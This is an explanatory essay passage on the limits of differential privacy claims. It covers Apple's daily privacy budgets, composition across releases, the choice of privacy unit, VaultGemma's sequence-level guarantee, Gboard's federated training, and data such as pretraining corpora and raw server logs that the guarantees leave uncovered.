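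Apple's "privacy budget" for each kind of data limited how fast privacy loss grew but not how large it could get, because the Mac topped up the budget every 24 hours. Unused allowance rolled over, so someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could then type 20 of them in ten languages, and the Mac would send ten in one report and ten in the next. The budget also counted items rather than ε, so a new word at ε = 2 used no more of it than an emoji at ε = 1.

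Adding the daily maximum of 16 over 30 days gives a total privacy loss of 480, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10²⁰⁸. The files permitted that much, but real devices stayed below it. The maximum on the Mac was 6 per day, or 180 in 30 days, because deep links did not yet work there. iPhones did send deep links but only one new word per day, so their maximum was 14 per day, or 420 in 30 days. All three totals are too high to limit an attacker in any useful way.

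Apple could also change the privacy settings without telling anyone. It doubled the allowance for new words between two minor versions of macOS. In a test version of iOS 11, Tang and colleagues found that the permitted daily privacy loss had risen by at least 29. The program did have a built-in maximum of ε = 2 per item, which effectively blocked it from sending anything with a higher setting.

### Apple's reply, and the numbers it published

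Frank McSherry illustrated the danger to Wired with a phone that reports every day, at ε = 14, whether its owner has a one-in-a-million disease. After one report, the company could be about 50 percent sure that the owner has it, and after two, virtually certain. The arithmetic is right, but the example uses the whole daily allowance on a single fact. In the files that Tang and colleagues found, health data was limited to two items per week at ε = 1 each, so reaching 14 would take seven weeks.

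Apple objected to adding the privacy losses together. It told Wired that it doesn't combine different kinds of data or build profiles of people over time, and that it wasn't sure how anyone could meaningfully correlate emoji with health data. It also pointed out that users have to opt in, and that it limits storage and throws away IP addresses. Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, replied that differential privacy is supposed to hold even if the company behaves badly, and that Apple could change those other safeguards without users knowing.

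Apple then published much of what the critics had asked for. Its *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, from December 2017, explains that the guarantee applies to single events, such as typing one emoji. Reports carry no device identifier. A server with restricted access removes the IP addresses, discards any link between records from the same person and shuffles their order.

Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* lists an ε of 4 for emoji, with one report per day. It lists the same ε for typing suggestions, lookup hints and two features of the Safari browser, with two reports per day. For the types of health data that people edit, but not the data itself, ε is 2, with one report per day. If each feature with two reports has its own allowance, the total is 38 per day, or 1,140 in 30 days. That is more than twice the total that Tang and colleagues calculated, although it covers a somewhat different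 list of features.

The digital rights organization Access Now concluded in *Differential privacy, part 3* that these disclosures did not change the main finding that the privacy loss has no upper bound in the long run. It also reported that Apple kept the data for up to three months. A copy of Apple's overview archived in 2022 gives a maximum of 18 months, long enough for the emoji reports alone to reach an ε of about 2,190.

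Such a total matters in practice only if someone can tell which reports came from the same phone. Under Apple's published emoji settings, for example, a single report reveals little. The phone picks one of 65,536 formulas at random and uses it to assign the emoji to one of 1,024 positions in a row of bits. It sets that bit to 1 and the rest to 0, then flips each bit with a probability of about 12 percent, so a report typically contains more than a hundred false 1s. After seeing one report, an analyst who had considered all 2,600 emoji equally likely would have only about a one in 350 chance of guessing the right one.

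But if the phone reports the same favorite emoji ten days in a row, the bit for that emoji will be 1 in about nine of the ten reports, while the bit for any other emoji will be 1 in about one report. An analyst who knows that all ten reports came from one phone would usually be more than 98 percent sure which emoji is the favorite.

Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023), in *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*, built an attack on this principle. The attacker sorts emoji into groups by skin tone, or news sites by political leaning, and calculates which group best explains a person's noisy reports, without needing to identify any single emoji or site. With ε at 4 for emoji and 8 for websites, the attack did much better than guessing once there were enough reports. It worked best on people who strongly preferred one group and used it often. An attacker could also estimate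 when the answer was likely to be right, and so pick out those people.

The attack fails if Apple really discards the links between reports, but Gadotti and colleagues, like Korolova, object to relying on Apple to do so. They add that if we trust Apple to remove every identifier, it could mostly have collected the true emoji without noise. That seems right for emoji, but a rare word or web address can identify someone by itself, so the noise still helps there.

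Each device also keeps a log of the reports it sent, and Apple's servers can't anonymize that copy. Chourasia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework*, found iPhone logs that had leaked onto the public internet and decoded private information from them, including Safari domains and emoji signals.

Paul Francis, a privacy researcher, defended Apple in a 2017 article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He argued that ε describes only the worst case, so we can't use the values from the code to judge how safe Apple's data is. His own group had collected statistics from more than 13,000 users at ε = 1, and he thought it could have collected far more without coming close to identifying anyone. Still, he said Apple had over-hyped differential privacy.

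Both sides can be right. Apple's users may well have been safe, but over months of collection, any protection they had came from how Apple handled the reports rather than from differential privacy.

### What Apple says now

Apple's current public statements are less specific than those of 2017. In *Device Analytics & Privacy*, Apple tells iPhone users that personal data is not logged, removed from reports, or "subject to privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy". According to *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026), since iOS 17 Apple has collected photo metadata, such as tags and locations, using both DP and secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets servers add up reports without seeing any single one.

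In 2025, Apple described how it uses DP to improve Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. One feature, Genmoji, draws a new emoji from a written prompt. Apple queries randomly chosen phones about whether a certain fragment has appeared in their prompts, and each phone sometimes returns a random answer instead of the true one. Apple says it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it.

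For longer texts, such as emails, Apple first has a language model write synthetic messages. Apple then sends numerical summaries of these messages to some phones. Each phone compares the summaries with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports, with noise, which synthetic message is most similar. The emails never leave the phone, and Apple learns which topics are common. Only users who share device analytics take part. Apple planned to extend the Genmoji method to its writing tools and several image features.

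In the post, Apple promises a "mathematical guarantee" but gives no value for ε, no limit on how often it may query the same phone, and no lifetime total for privacy loss. The threshold of hundreds of users protects rare prompts from discovery, but it doesn't limit how much one phone's answers reveal over a year of queries.

### How to ask the same people again

Joseph, Ullman and colleagues write in *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* that the published research on Google's and Microsoft's systems suggests difficulties similar to Apple's. Each way of reducing the privacy loss has a weakness.

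A device can memorize its noisy answer and repeat it whenever the company asks, so that nobody can average the noise away. This works until the true answer changes. Suppose the students in the two-coin survey now answer every month whether they have ever used drugs. Each student flips the coins once to set the report for a true answer of "yes" and once for "no", then reuses those two reports. The two reports differ with probability 5/8, and if they do, the student's report switches in the month when he first uses drugs. A student whose true answer stays the same never switches, so a switch proves that the student first used drugs that month, and the monthly reports together don't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε.

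RAPPOR, Google's system for the Chrome browser, adds fresh noise to the memorized answer each time, which makes a switch to a different memorized answer harder to detect. But every new true value needs a new memorized answer, and Joseph and colleagues say the formal privacy loss still accumulates. They also examined Microsoft's version, whose guarantee depends on how other users behave and may not protect people with unusual habits.

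Another approach is to collect new data only when something has changed. If each phone reported only when its owner's habits changed, the report itself would reveal the change. Joseph and colleagues instead have each device compare its recent data with its data from the last update and cast a noisy vote on whether the published statistic is out of date. The server collects new estimates only if enough devices vote that it is.

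A simple vote would cause needless privacy loss, because a small shift could make some devices vote "yes" in every round without ever reaching the threshold. Instead, devices that have seen a large change vote every time, and those that have seen a smaller one vote only occasionally. Privacy loss then grows with the number of real changes rather than the number of rounds. Each device can also send information based on its data only a limited number of times, after which it sends only noise. This always keeps the total loss below a fixed ε. But if habits change often, the devices reach their limits and the statistics become outdated.

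A company can also set a lifetime cap. When Access Now read Chrome's code in 2017, it found 135 statistics that the browser could report through RAPPOR, with permanent limits on privacy loss. For 107 of them, ε was 2.04 for one report and 4.39 for all reports of the same value. For the other 28, the figures were 3.15 and 7.78. Wired put the upper limit at 8 or 9 over a user's lifetime, which sounds far better than Apple's numbers.

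But Chrome's limit on privacy loss applied separately to each value of each statistic. If a browser reported a single value for every statistic and used up each limit, the total privacy loss would be about 688. Visits to two similar web addresses counted against separate limits. Closely related statistics also had separate limits, so when a site showed a banner for an app and the user dismissed it, Chrome could report the site's address twice. Apple handled this better by applying one limit to all emoji and another to all health data. A sound design would combine Apple's shared limits with Google's permanent ones.

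A cap on the privacy loss from everything a person ever sends would be much more restrictive than a cap per report or per day. If a phone had a lifetime ε of 8 for one yes-or-no question and had to answer it daily for ten years, each answer would get an ε of about 0.002 and would be true 50.05 percent of the time. Companies that want daily statistics from the same people therefore have a strong reason to promise protection per report or per day and say little about the total.

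### The training runs before the last one

Developers of AI models can also lose track of privacy when they choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far the model moves at each training step or how strongly to clip the gradients. They usually train many versions and keep the best before training the final model. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) describes a common practice of running this search without DP, then training once more with DP using the best settings. The ε of that last run doesn't include any privacy lost during the search.

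To show that a model's settings, or hyperparameters, can leak information on their own, Papernot and Steinke trained a simple classifier on 40 artificial data points. One setting controlled how heavily the classifier was penalized for mistakes. When they added eight outliers, the best value was around 8. Without the outliers, raising the setting only made the results worse. Someone who learned that the developer had chosen 8 could therefore guess that the data included the outliers, even if the final training run leaked nothing. The example is contrived, and one person among a million would rarely shift a setting like this. Papernot and Steinke call hyperparameters a narrow channel. But a worst-case guarantee must also cover the people whose data does shift the setting.

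The natural fix is to use DP in every run of the search. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings at ε = 1 each and publishes the best model. By composition, the total ε can be as high as 20, and Papernot and Steinke show that for some algorithms it is that high, even though the developer publishes only one result. The best of 20 runs is bad only if all 20 are bad. If one person's record makes each run e times as likely to be bad, it makes all 20 being bad e²⁰ times as likely.

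The developer can avoid most of this privacy loss by running the search a random number of times and keeping the number secret. A bad result may then just mean that there was only one run. If the number of runs follows a geometric distribution (the developer flips a biased coin after each run and stops at the first heads), the total privacy loss is at most 3ε. With a logarithmic distribution, it is at most 2ε. In the example, the developer would report an ε of 3 or 2 instead of 20.

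The drawback is that the search may end too early. With an average of 20 runs, the geometric version stops after a single run 5 percent of the time, and the logarithmic version 22 percent of the time. The proof also assumes that the developer picks the settings at random from a list fixed in advance. Developers often look at each result before deciding what to try next, which requires a different analysis.

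These exact multiples hold when δ is zero. The calculation is more complicated for DP-SGD, but Papernot and Steinke find that ε may double or triple once the search is included. They suggest that developers who find this increase unacceptable state both values, one for the final run and one for the whole process. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, compares several ways of counting the privacy loss from 100 runs and warns that private tuning is still "in its infancy".

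### Several releases about the same people

An organization may correctly measure the privacy loss from each release but never add the losses together. Access Now imagines a teacher whose system gives noisy answers to questions about test scores. Two students each have their own privacy budget. If they share their answers, a classmate's privacy loss is the sum of both budgets, an ε of 20 in this example, and they can average the answers to get closer to his true score than either could alone.

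Companies create the same situation when they retrain a model. Suppose a company trains a new model on the same users' data every three months, each time with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. After four years it has released 16 models, and adding up their ε values gives 32. Gomez and colleagues recommend a different measure, μ, which gives a tighter total. Each model has a μ of about 0.5, and the total μ is the square root of the sum of the squares. For 16 models that is 2, equivalent to an ε of about 10.

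The difference still matters to the users. An attacker who accepts false alarms on 1 percent of non-members can detect at most 3.4 percent of members with one model and at most 37 percent with all 16. The company could truthfully announce ε = 2 with every new model, even as this limit rises.

When the releases come from different organizations, there may be nobody who can add up the total privacy loss, because each organization may know only about its own share. Suppose a hospital, an insurer, a pharmacy, a laboratory and a health app each publish statistics at ε = 1, and all five depend on whether Anna has a disease that affects one person in a hundred. Any one release could raise an attacker's estimate of the probability that she has it from 1 percent to at most 2.7 percent. Together, the five could raise it to as much as 60 percent.

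## Protecting a record is not protecting a person

Anna may appear many times in a single dataset, and the protection ε gives her then depends on the privacy unit. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) lists individual people, households and single events as possible units.

Suppose a messaging app publishes how many messages mentioned a certain antidepressant last year, with enough noise for ε = 2 per message. That takes very little noise, and the published figure is usually within one of the true count. If Anna sent 50 of those messages, removing her lowers the count by 50, and nobody would mistake that for noise. By group privacy, her bound is 50 × 2 = 100. The algorithm and the noise are the same in every row of this table:

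| Privacy unit | Messages it covers | ε | Probabilities may differ by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 1 | 2 | 7.4 |
| One user's day | 5 | 10 | 22,000 |
| One user | 50 | 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| A household of four such users | 200 | 400 | 5 × 10¹⁷³ |

The company could truthfully advertise any of these values. The term "record-level" is also ambiguous, because a record in a hospital's database might be one blood test or a patient's whole history.

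Multiplying ε is enough only if δ is zero. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the general rule for a person with k records. Her ε is kε, and her δ is

δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ per record, someone with five records has a δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is still small. It rises to 0.41 with 12 records and exceeds 1 with 13. At that point the formula provides no guarantee, because no probability can exceed 1.

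### A hospital with three values of ε

In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, a post on the blog Ted is writing things, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines imagines a model that predicts how long hospital patients will stay. A first calculation gives ε = 42 per patient. Better accounting halves that to 21 without changing the training, but 21 is still far too large to limit an attacker. So he also calculates ε for smaller units, and gets 7 per visit and 2 per diagnosis. In his example, 75 percent of patients have visited only once, so their personal ε is 7, while another 15 percent have visited twice and have a personal ε of 14.

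The model hides the details of a hospital visit moderately well, but may not hide that the visit happened. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Anna received a particular diagnosis. With ε at 2, the model can raise his estimate to 45 percent at most. If he instead wants to know whether she went to hospital at all, and she went once, his estimate could rise from 10 percent to more than 99 percent.

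The ε of 21 applies to the least protected patients, the remaining tenth, who have been to hospital three times or more and are probably sicker than the rest. Even the ε of 2 can understate the risk. If doctors enter Anna's diabetes at each of three visits, hiding it means hiding three diagnoses. Her ε for that one fact is then 6, and the attacker could reach 98 percent.

Desfontaines offers these figures as a supplement to the total. The worst case is still 21, but the other figures may reassure someone deciding whether to publish the model. He cites Facebook as a real example. For a dataset about web addresses that its users had shared, its analysts first calculated the privacy loss for each kind of interaction, then used that to work out the loss for users with different numbers of interactions. A hospital that used such a breakdown to advertise the 2 and left out the 21 would be privacy-washing.

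### What VaultGemma protects

A hospital knows which visits belong to which patient, but developers of language models mostly train on text from the web, where nobody has a reliable list of who wrote what.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. The company's announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), calls it the largest open model yet to be fully pre-trained with DP. The technical report, also titled *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly 750 words of English.

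Google made these sequences by cutting up long documents and packing short ones together. A short blog post may therefore share its unit with strangers' texts, while a long memoir about an illness fills dozens of units. Google also sampled some sources more heavily than others, so a document could enter the training data up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate unit. If each of a post's seven copies falls within a single sequence, the general formula gives that post an ε of 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. For a blogger whose writing fills 13 sequences, or about 10,000 words, the formula gives no guarantee. A calculation specific to DP-SGD might give a much stronger guarantee, but the report states one only per sequence.

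Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". They acknowledge that if many sequences contain information about a fact, the model will generally be able to provide it.

Sequence-level differential privacy protects a secret that is hard to guess if it appears in only one sequence. With ε at 2, adding one sequence can make an answer at most 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny δ. If the model had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing Anna's phone number without her text, it has at most about a seven-in-a-billion chance with it. But for a yes-or-no question, such as whether Anna has had cancer, the same factor could raise the chance of a "yes" from 10 percent to 74 percent.

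To test VaultGemma for memorization, Google gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma showed no memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without DP showed some. However, models are most likely to memorize text that is repeated many times, and a random sample contains few such passages because most text occurs only once or a few times.

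Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, therefore chose passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them word for word, and 9.8 percent when it had five tries. Gemma 2 2B, which has a similar recipe but no DP, managed 10.9 percent on the first try. (It is also twice the size, and larger models memorize more, so DP may not deserve all the credit for the difference.)

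Diwan and colleagues couldn't check whether Google had trained on these passages, but one of their examples is persuasive evidence that it had. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of effectively random characters, the model produced the second half. At ε = 2, the model could hardly have learned the hash from a single training sequence, so the hash presumably appeared in many. This doesn't violate Google's guarantee, which never covered text repeated across sequences.

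Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page gives ε and δ and describes the guarantee as "sequence-level", which is more than many companies disclose. But it also advertises "private by design" and "Helps ensure privacy compliance". A buyer who must comply with a privacy law needs to know how well the model protects people, and the page gives no figure for that.

Even this narrow guarantee has come with a large loss of accuracy. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11 percent and the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 40. Some of the gap may be due to Gemma 3's newer recipe, since VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's. The report compares VaultGemma's overall performance to that of GPT-2, a model about five years older. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the same two Gemma models' writing is factually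 correct. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5 percent and Gemma 3 averaged 50.4. A gap is to be expected from a method that suppresses rare material, since much of science appears only rarely on the web.

Developers have since applied DP to later stages of training, where the choice of unit matters just as much. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the prompt as its unit, so a person who has sent a chatbot 50 prompts is in the same position as Anna with her 50 messages. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) is about fine-tuning a code-completion model (training it further on specialized data), possibly for a single user or project. A trade secret may run through hundreds of files in such a project, and a guarantee per file would do little to protect it.

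### Training with the user as the unit

Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that user-level DP would be the better choice where data clearly belongs to particular users. Email is a good example. Chua and colleagues used a collection of emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, with about 240,000 training records. The median sender wrote two of them and the busiest wrote 5,049. With ε = 2 per record and δ = 0, the bound on ε would be 4 for the median sender and 10,098 for the busiest.

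An attacker may not need to know any particular email. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) describes how an attacker can work out whether a model was fine-tuned on a person's texts by using other samples of their writing. It calls user-level DP the strongest protection against such attacks.

*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) explains two ways to provide user-level privacy. Both begin by limiting how many examples each user may contribute.

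In the first, the developer runs ordinary DP-SGD on the remaining examples, with more noise, and converts the per-example guarantee into a per-user one. The general formula for this conversion is hard to use, because δ grows so fast that the developer has to start from an extremely small one. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact conversion for DP-SGD. In the settings tested, ε grew almost in proportion to the number of examples per user, whereas under the general formula it grew exponentially.

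In the second method, the program picks users at random instead of examples. It averages the gradients of each chosen user's examples, clips that average and adds noise. Anna then has the same maximum influence on a training step whether she wrote five emails or five thousand. Charles and colleagues found that this method usually works better, especially if each user's examples are varied.

Raising the limit on examples per user keeps more data but requires more noise in the first method. Ganesh and Charles found that the median number of examples per user works well as the limit in that method. For the Enron emails, that would mean keeping at most two emails from each sender and discarding 5,047 from the busiest.

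Chua and colleagues measured the cost in accuracy by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means that it does about as well as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model with the second method, using ten records per unit at each step:

| | No noise | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 18.6 | 29.9 | 34.0 |
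| Book summaries | 24.1 | 27.0 | 27.4 |

These are the losses from user-level DP compared with no DP, so they don't show how much comes from protecting users rather than records. The book summaries also show how the available data can determine the unit of protection. The dataset doesn't list the books' authors, so Chua and colleagues had to protect each book instead, and someone who wrote ten books would count as ten units.

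The loss depends heavily on the number of users. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* warns of a major drop in performance when a dataset has few users, though more data from each one can make up for some of this. *Learning discrete distributions* (2020) studied how many users an organization needs to estimate how common items such as words are. Under the standard methods, privacy requires the same number of extra users however many items each user contributes. A better method can divide that number by the square root of the number of items per user, so 100 items per user would cut it about tenfold.

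### Phone keyboards

Federated learning makes the mismatch between records and people especially clear, because everything on a phone usually belongs to one person. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) argues that sampling individual examples, the usual approach in central training, often gives weaker guarantees in this setting and doesn't protect users who contribute several examples. This criticism is fair for any system that clips and hides single examples, but it doesn't apply to the largest known deployment, Google's phone keyboard Gboard, which suggests the next word as people type.

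In each round of training, the server sends the current model to several thousand phones. Each phone trains it on its owner's text and returns a single update. The system clips the whole update to a limit, so even a phone with ten thousand messages can't influence the model more than that limit allows. The server then adds noise. Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) announced the first such model, for Spanish, and stressed that the guarantee covers all the data on each device.

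By February 2024, Google had more than 30 of these models in use. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that the models' ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. To reach 0.994 for the model in Brazil, Google used more than 12,000 phones in every round and let each phone take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. For the model in Spain, ε fell from 8.9 to 5.37 and then to 3.42 as the methods improved.

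VaultGemma's ε of 2 covers about 750 words, while the Spanish keyboard's ε of 3.42 covers everything that a phone contributes to the model. VaultGemma's lower ε therefore doesn't show that it is more private.

The keyboard models lost almost no accuracy. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared them in live tests with neural networks without DP. With DP, users in the United States picked the suggested words 0.39 percent less often, and users in Brazil 0.18 percent more often. But these models are tiny, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, so VaultGemma is at least 150 times as large. They also draw on enormous numbers of people. Among the models that rank candidate words during typing, the one for Russian could draw on about 6.6 million phones and had an ε of 5.13, while the one for Portugal could draw on about 830,000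 and had an ε of 9.56. A hospital with 5,000 patients could not come close to the Brazilian setup.

Xu and colleagues also define the unit more exactly than the announcement, which uses the term "user-level" DP. The unit is a device, so someone who types on both a phone and a tablet counts as two. The stated values don't account for a "modest amount" of hyperparameter tuning, and the guarantee doesn't cover the public web text on which Google first trained the models. If a phone contributes to both a next-word model and a ranking model, its two privacy losses also add up. The claim is still meaningful, because a person with two devices in Brazil would have an ε of only about 2 for the next-word model.

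### Secrets that several people write about

User-level DP limits how much difference Anna's own texts can make. It can hide her secret no better than leaving out her texts would have.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that for language, protecting everything one person wrote is often not enough. In its main example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob mentions it to Charlie. If a developer removes all of Alice's messages, Bob's still reveal the divorce. Treating each conversation as the unit of protection would cover Bob's replies to Alice, but not what he told Charlie.

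A secret may belong to someone who isn't a user. In the Enron emails, Brown and colleagues found an employee who had sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange her insurance. She had no emails of her own in the collection, so a privacy unit based on the sender doesn't represent her.

The differential privacy guarantee for a shared secret gets weaker with each person who writes it down, even if the group keeps it confidential from everyone else. More than 300 journalists spent a year discussing the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore shell companies, before they published anything. If someone had trained a model on their emails with ε = 1 per journalist, the bound for a name that 300 of them had written about would be ε = 300. A company credit card number shared by a hundred employees has the same problem.

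DP protects information because it is rare, not because it is secret. This usually works, since most private facts are rare. But a home address that a harasser has posted on 50 forums appears as often as many harmless facts, and a model may learn it just as easily. Removing duplicate texts before training helps if the posts are identical, but not much if people tell the same secret in different words.

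Brown and colleagues describe the ideal as "secret-level" DP, which would make the secret itself the unit, wherever it appears and whoever wrote it. To apply this to Alice's divorce, someone would have to find every passage that gives it away, including a question from Bob about custody of the children. DP is appealing because it protects every unit regardless of its contents, so nobody has to make such judgments.

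They accept that training on text with DP is better for an individual than training without it, but they object to calling the result "privacy-preserving". They would train language models only on text that people meant for the general public, and adapt a model to private text only for the person who wrote it, on that person's own device.

The second half of that proposal avoids the problem of units almost entirely, since nobody else uses the adapted model. The first half is harder to carry out. Web pages seldom record what their authors intended, and a post about Alice's divorce may be public because Bob wanted it to be. Someone would have to judge, for each text, whose secret it was and who was supposed to know.

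## Data and parts of the system that the guarantee leaves out

Even a guarantee for everything Anna wrote covers only what one algorithm does with it. Suppose she uses a health clinic's chatbot. The clinic took a language model that another company had trained on web pages and fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on its patients' messages, with ε = 1 per patient. It now advertises a "differentially private assistant". Anna's data turns up in six places:

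| Stage | What it holds about Anna | Does ε = 1 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Her messages on their way to the clinic | No |
| Storage | The original messages, kept for training | No |
| Pretraining | Her posts about her illness on an old web forum | No |
| Fine-tuning | The influence of her messages on the model | Yes |
| Prompts | Her questions, and any medical files the chatbot looks up to answer them | No |
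| Logs | The clinic's record of each conversation | No |

### Raw data on the server

Researchers first proposed DP for database queries, as the Communications of the ACM article recounts, so the method assumes that somebody already holds the data. The clinic's training program has to read every message in its original form, but the guarantee covers only the resulting model.

NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* explains that central DP assumes whoever holds the data will not look at it or share it, and that nobody can break into their server. If any of these assumptions fails, a thief, a curious employee or a court can read Anna's messages word for word, whether ε was 1 or 0.01.

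In NIST's draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near and Darais (2023) warn that a breach of the raw data will "completely nullify" the guarantee. Strictly speaking, the model still reveals no more about Anna than before, but a thief who has the raw data can read her messages directly.

Encryption, tight control of the keys and early deletion do help here. Near and Darais point out that an organization publishing one fixed set of statistics can delete the raw data afterwards or lock it away. An organization that continues to answer new queries has to keep the data accessible, and so does a clinic that retrains its model every few months. The value of ε is the same whether the clinic keeps the messages for a day or for ten years. Near and Darais also warn organizations against using DP as an excuse to collect more data than they need.

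### One amount of noise, two values of ε

The clinic could instead leave the messages on patients' phones and use federated learning. Each phone clips its update and adds bell-curve noise before sending it to the server, which adds up the updates. Cyffers explains that the clinic can then calculate ε in two ways.

Suppose 10,000 phones take part, and each adds enough noise for a local ε of 10. When the server adds up their updates, the random errors partly cancel. The noise in the total is therefore only √10,000 = 100 times as large as the noise in one update. But Anna's largest possible contribution to the total is no bigger than before, so the noise hides it about 100 times better. In general, with n participants and the same noise and clipping,

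central ε ≈ local ε / √n

which here gives 10/100 = 0.1. The phones have done exactly the same thing in both calculations. The two values describe what different observers can learn:

| Observer | What they see | ε | Correct guesses between two equally likely versions of Anna's data, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server operator | Anna's own noisy update | 10 | about 84% |
| Someone who sees only the total | The sum of 10,000 noisy updates | about 0.1 | about 50.4% |

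(The last column assumes δ = 10⁻⁵ for the local guarantee. These figures are for one round of training, and further rounds raise both values of ε.)

The clinic can quote an ε of 0.1 only if patients trust the server's operator to add up the updates without examining, keeping or leaking any single one. Secure aggregation, which reveals only the total, can replace much of that trust. But Anna then depends on the other participants, because their noise protects her. If the operator secretly controlled 9,900 of the 10,000 phones, it could subtract what they sent. Only 100 people's noise would remain, and Anna's ε would rise to about 10/√100 = 1. Near and Darais therefore list secure computation as a model with an untrusted server but extra security assumptions.

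Cyffers concludes that people shouldn't dismiss a system with a large local ε just because a competitor quotes a small central one. If both have equally good safeguards, they may be equally private. To achieve ε = 0.1 even against the server's operator, each phone would have to add roughly 100 times as much noise, which would probably ruin the model. A trusted server has advantages, such as being able to remove outliers, but a company can also get a smaller ε simply by assuming more trust.

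### Pretraining on "public" data

The model in Anna's example was pretrained on the forum posts before the clinic downloaded it. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object to calling such a model private, because fine-tuning with DP gives "absolutely no privacy" to the pretraining data.

In one example, a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' chat messages with a strong differential privacy guarantee (ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻¹²). A customer named Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is", and the model completes the sentence correctly, adding his fax number, postal address and email address. When he complains, the company answers that the number came from a report he had sent to the government years earlier, not from the chat messages, so its guarantee still holds. The company is fictional, but Peter W. exists and GPT-2 does produce his phone number.

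The company's answer is mathematically correct. The two neighboring datasets in the definition of DP differ only in the fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained model in both cases. If that model already contains Peter's number, the fine-tuned model will produce the number with nearly the same probability whether or not Peter is a customer, which is all that ε = 0.1 requires. A calculation covering both stages would have to add the privacy loss from pretraining, and nobody can prove a finite limit on that loss for ordinary training.

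Peter had at least published his number himself. GPT-2's training data also included a transcript of several thousand chat messages about sensitive political topics, written by people who probably didn't know anyone was recording them. In another case, a programmer reportedly uploaded a cryptocurrency wallet's key by mistake, the coding assistant Copilot memorized it, and another user took money from the wallet.

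Tramèr and colleagues argue that training a model on personal data that is already online can add to the harm, because the model can spread the data much further. They compare this to doxing, in which someone gathers a person's scattered details and posts them where anyone can find them. The argument is convincing for the chat transcript, which few people would otherwise have come across, but less so for a phone number that any search engine returns at once.

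Users may not understand a company's explanation of the difference between public and private data. Tramèr and colleagues note that people already find DP hard to understand and may not know which of their data is public. The researchers fear that leaks from supposedly private models will make people distrust DP even where it covers all the data, as in a census.

Proposals for reducing the privacy risks of pretraining include using carefully chosen sources such as Wikipedia, asking people for consent, and applying DP to pretraining as well. Google later used DP to pretrain VaultGemma, but this greatly reduced accuracy, and the guarantee covers only individual sequences of text.

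### How much public data helps, and how the tests exaggerate it

Researchers argue for public pretraining because private models are much worse without it. On ImageNet, private training from scratch reaches only about 39 percent accuracy at ε = 8. A model first trained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8 percent at ε = 1, about the same as the best nonprivate model trained only on ImageNet. The survey *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports "only modest drops in utility" for language models fine-tuned privately after public pretraining. Some researchers treat public data as necessary, as in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023).

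Tramèr and colleagues suspect that these tests exaggerate the benefit, because the "private" data often closely resembles the public data. Researchers commonly pretrain a model on ImageNet and then fine-tune it with DP on CIFAR-10, which has pictures of ten kinds of things, such as cats and airplanes. ImageNet contains all ten, so the model can recognize cats before it sees any private picture. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web, reached 96.2 percent accuracy without training on any CIFAR-10 pictures, so by definition its result has ε = 0.

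Two groups pretrained on JFT, a collection of web images that Google has never released, and counted it as public data. They then treated ImageNet as the private dataset, although any researcher can download it.

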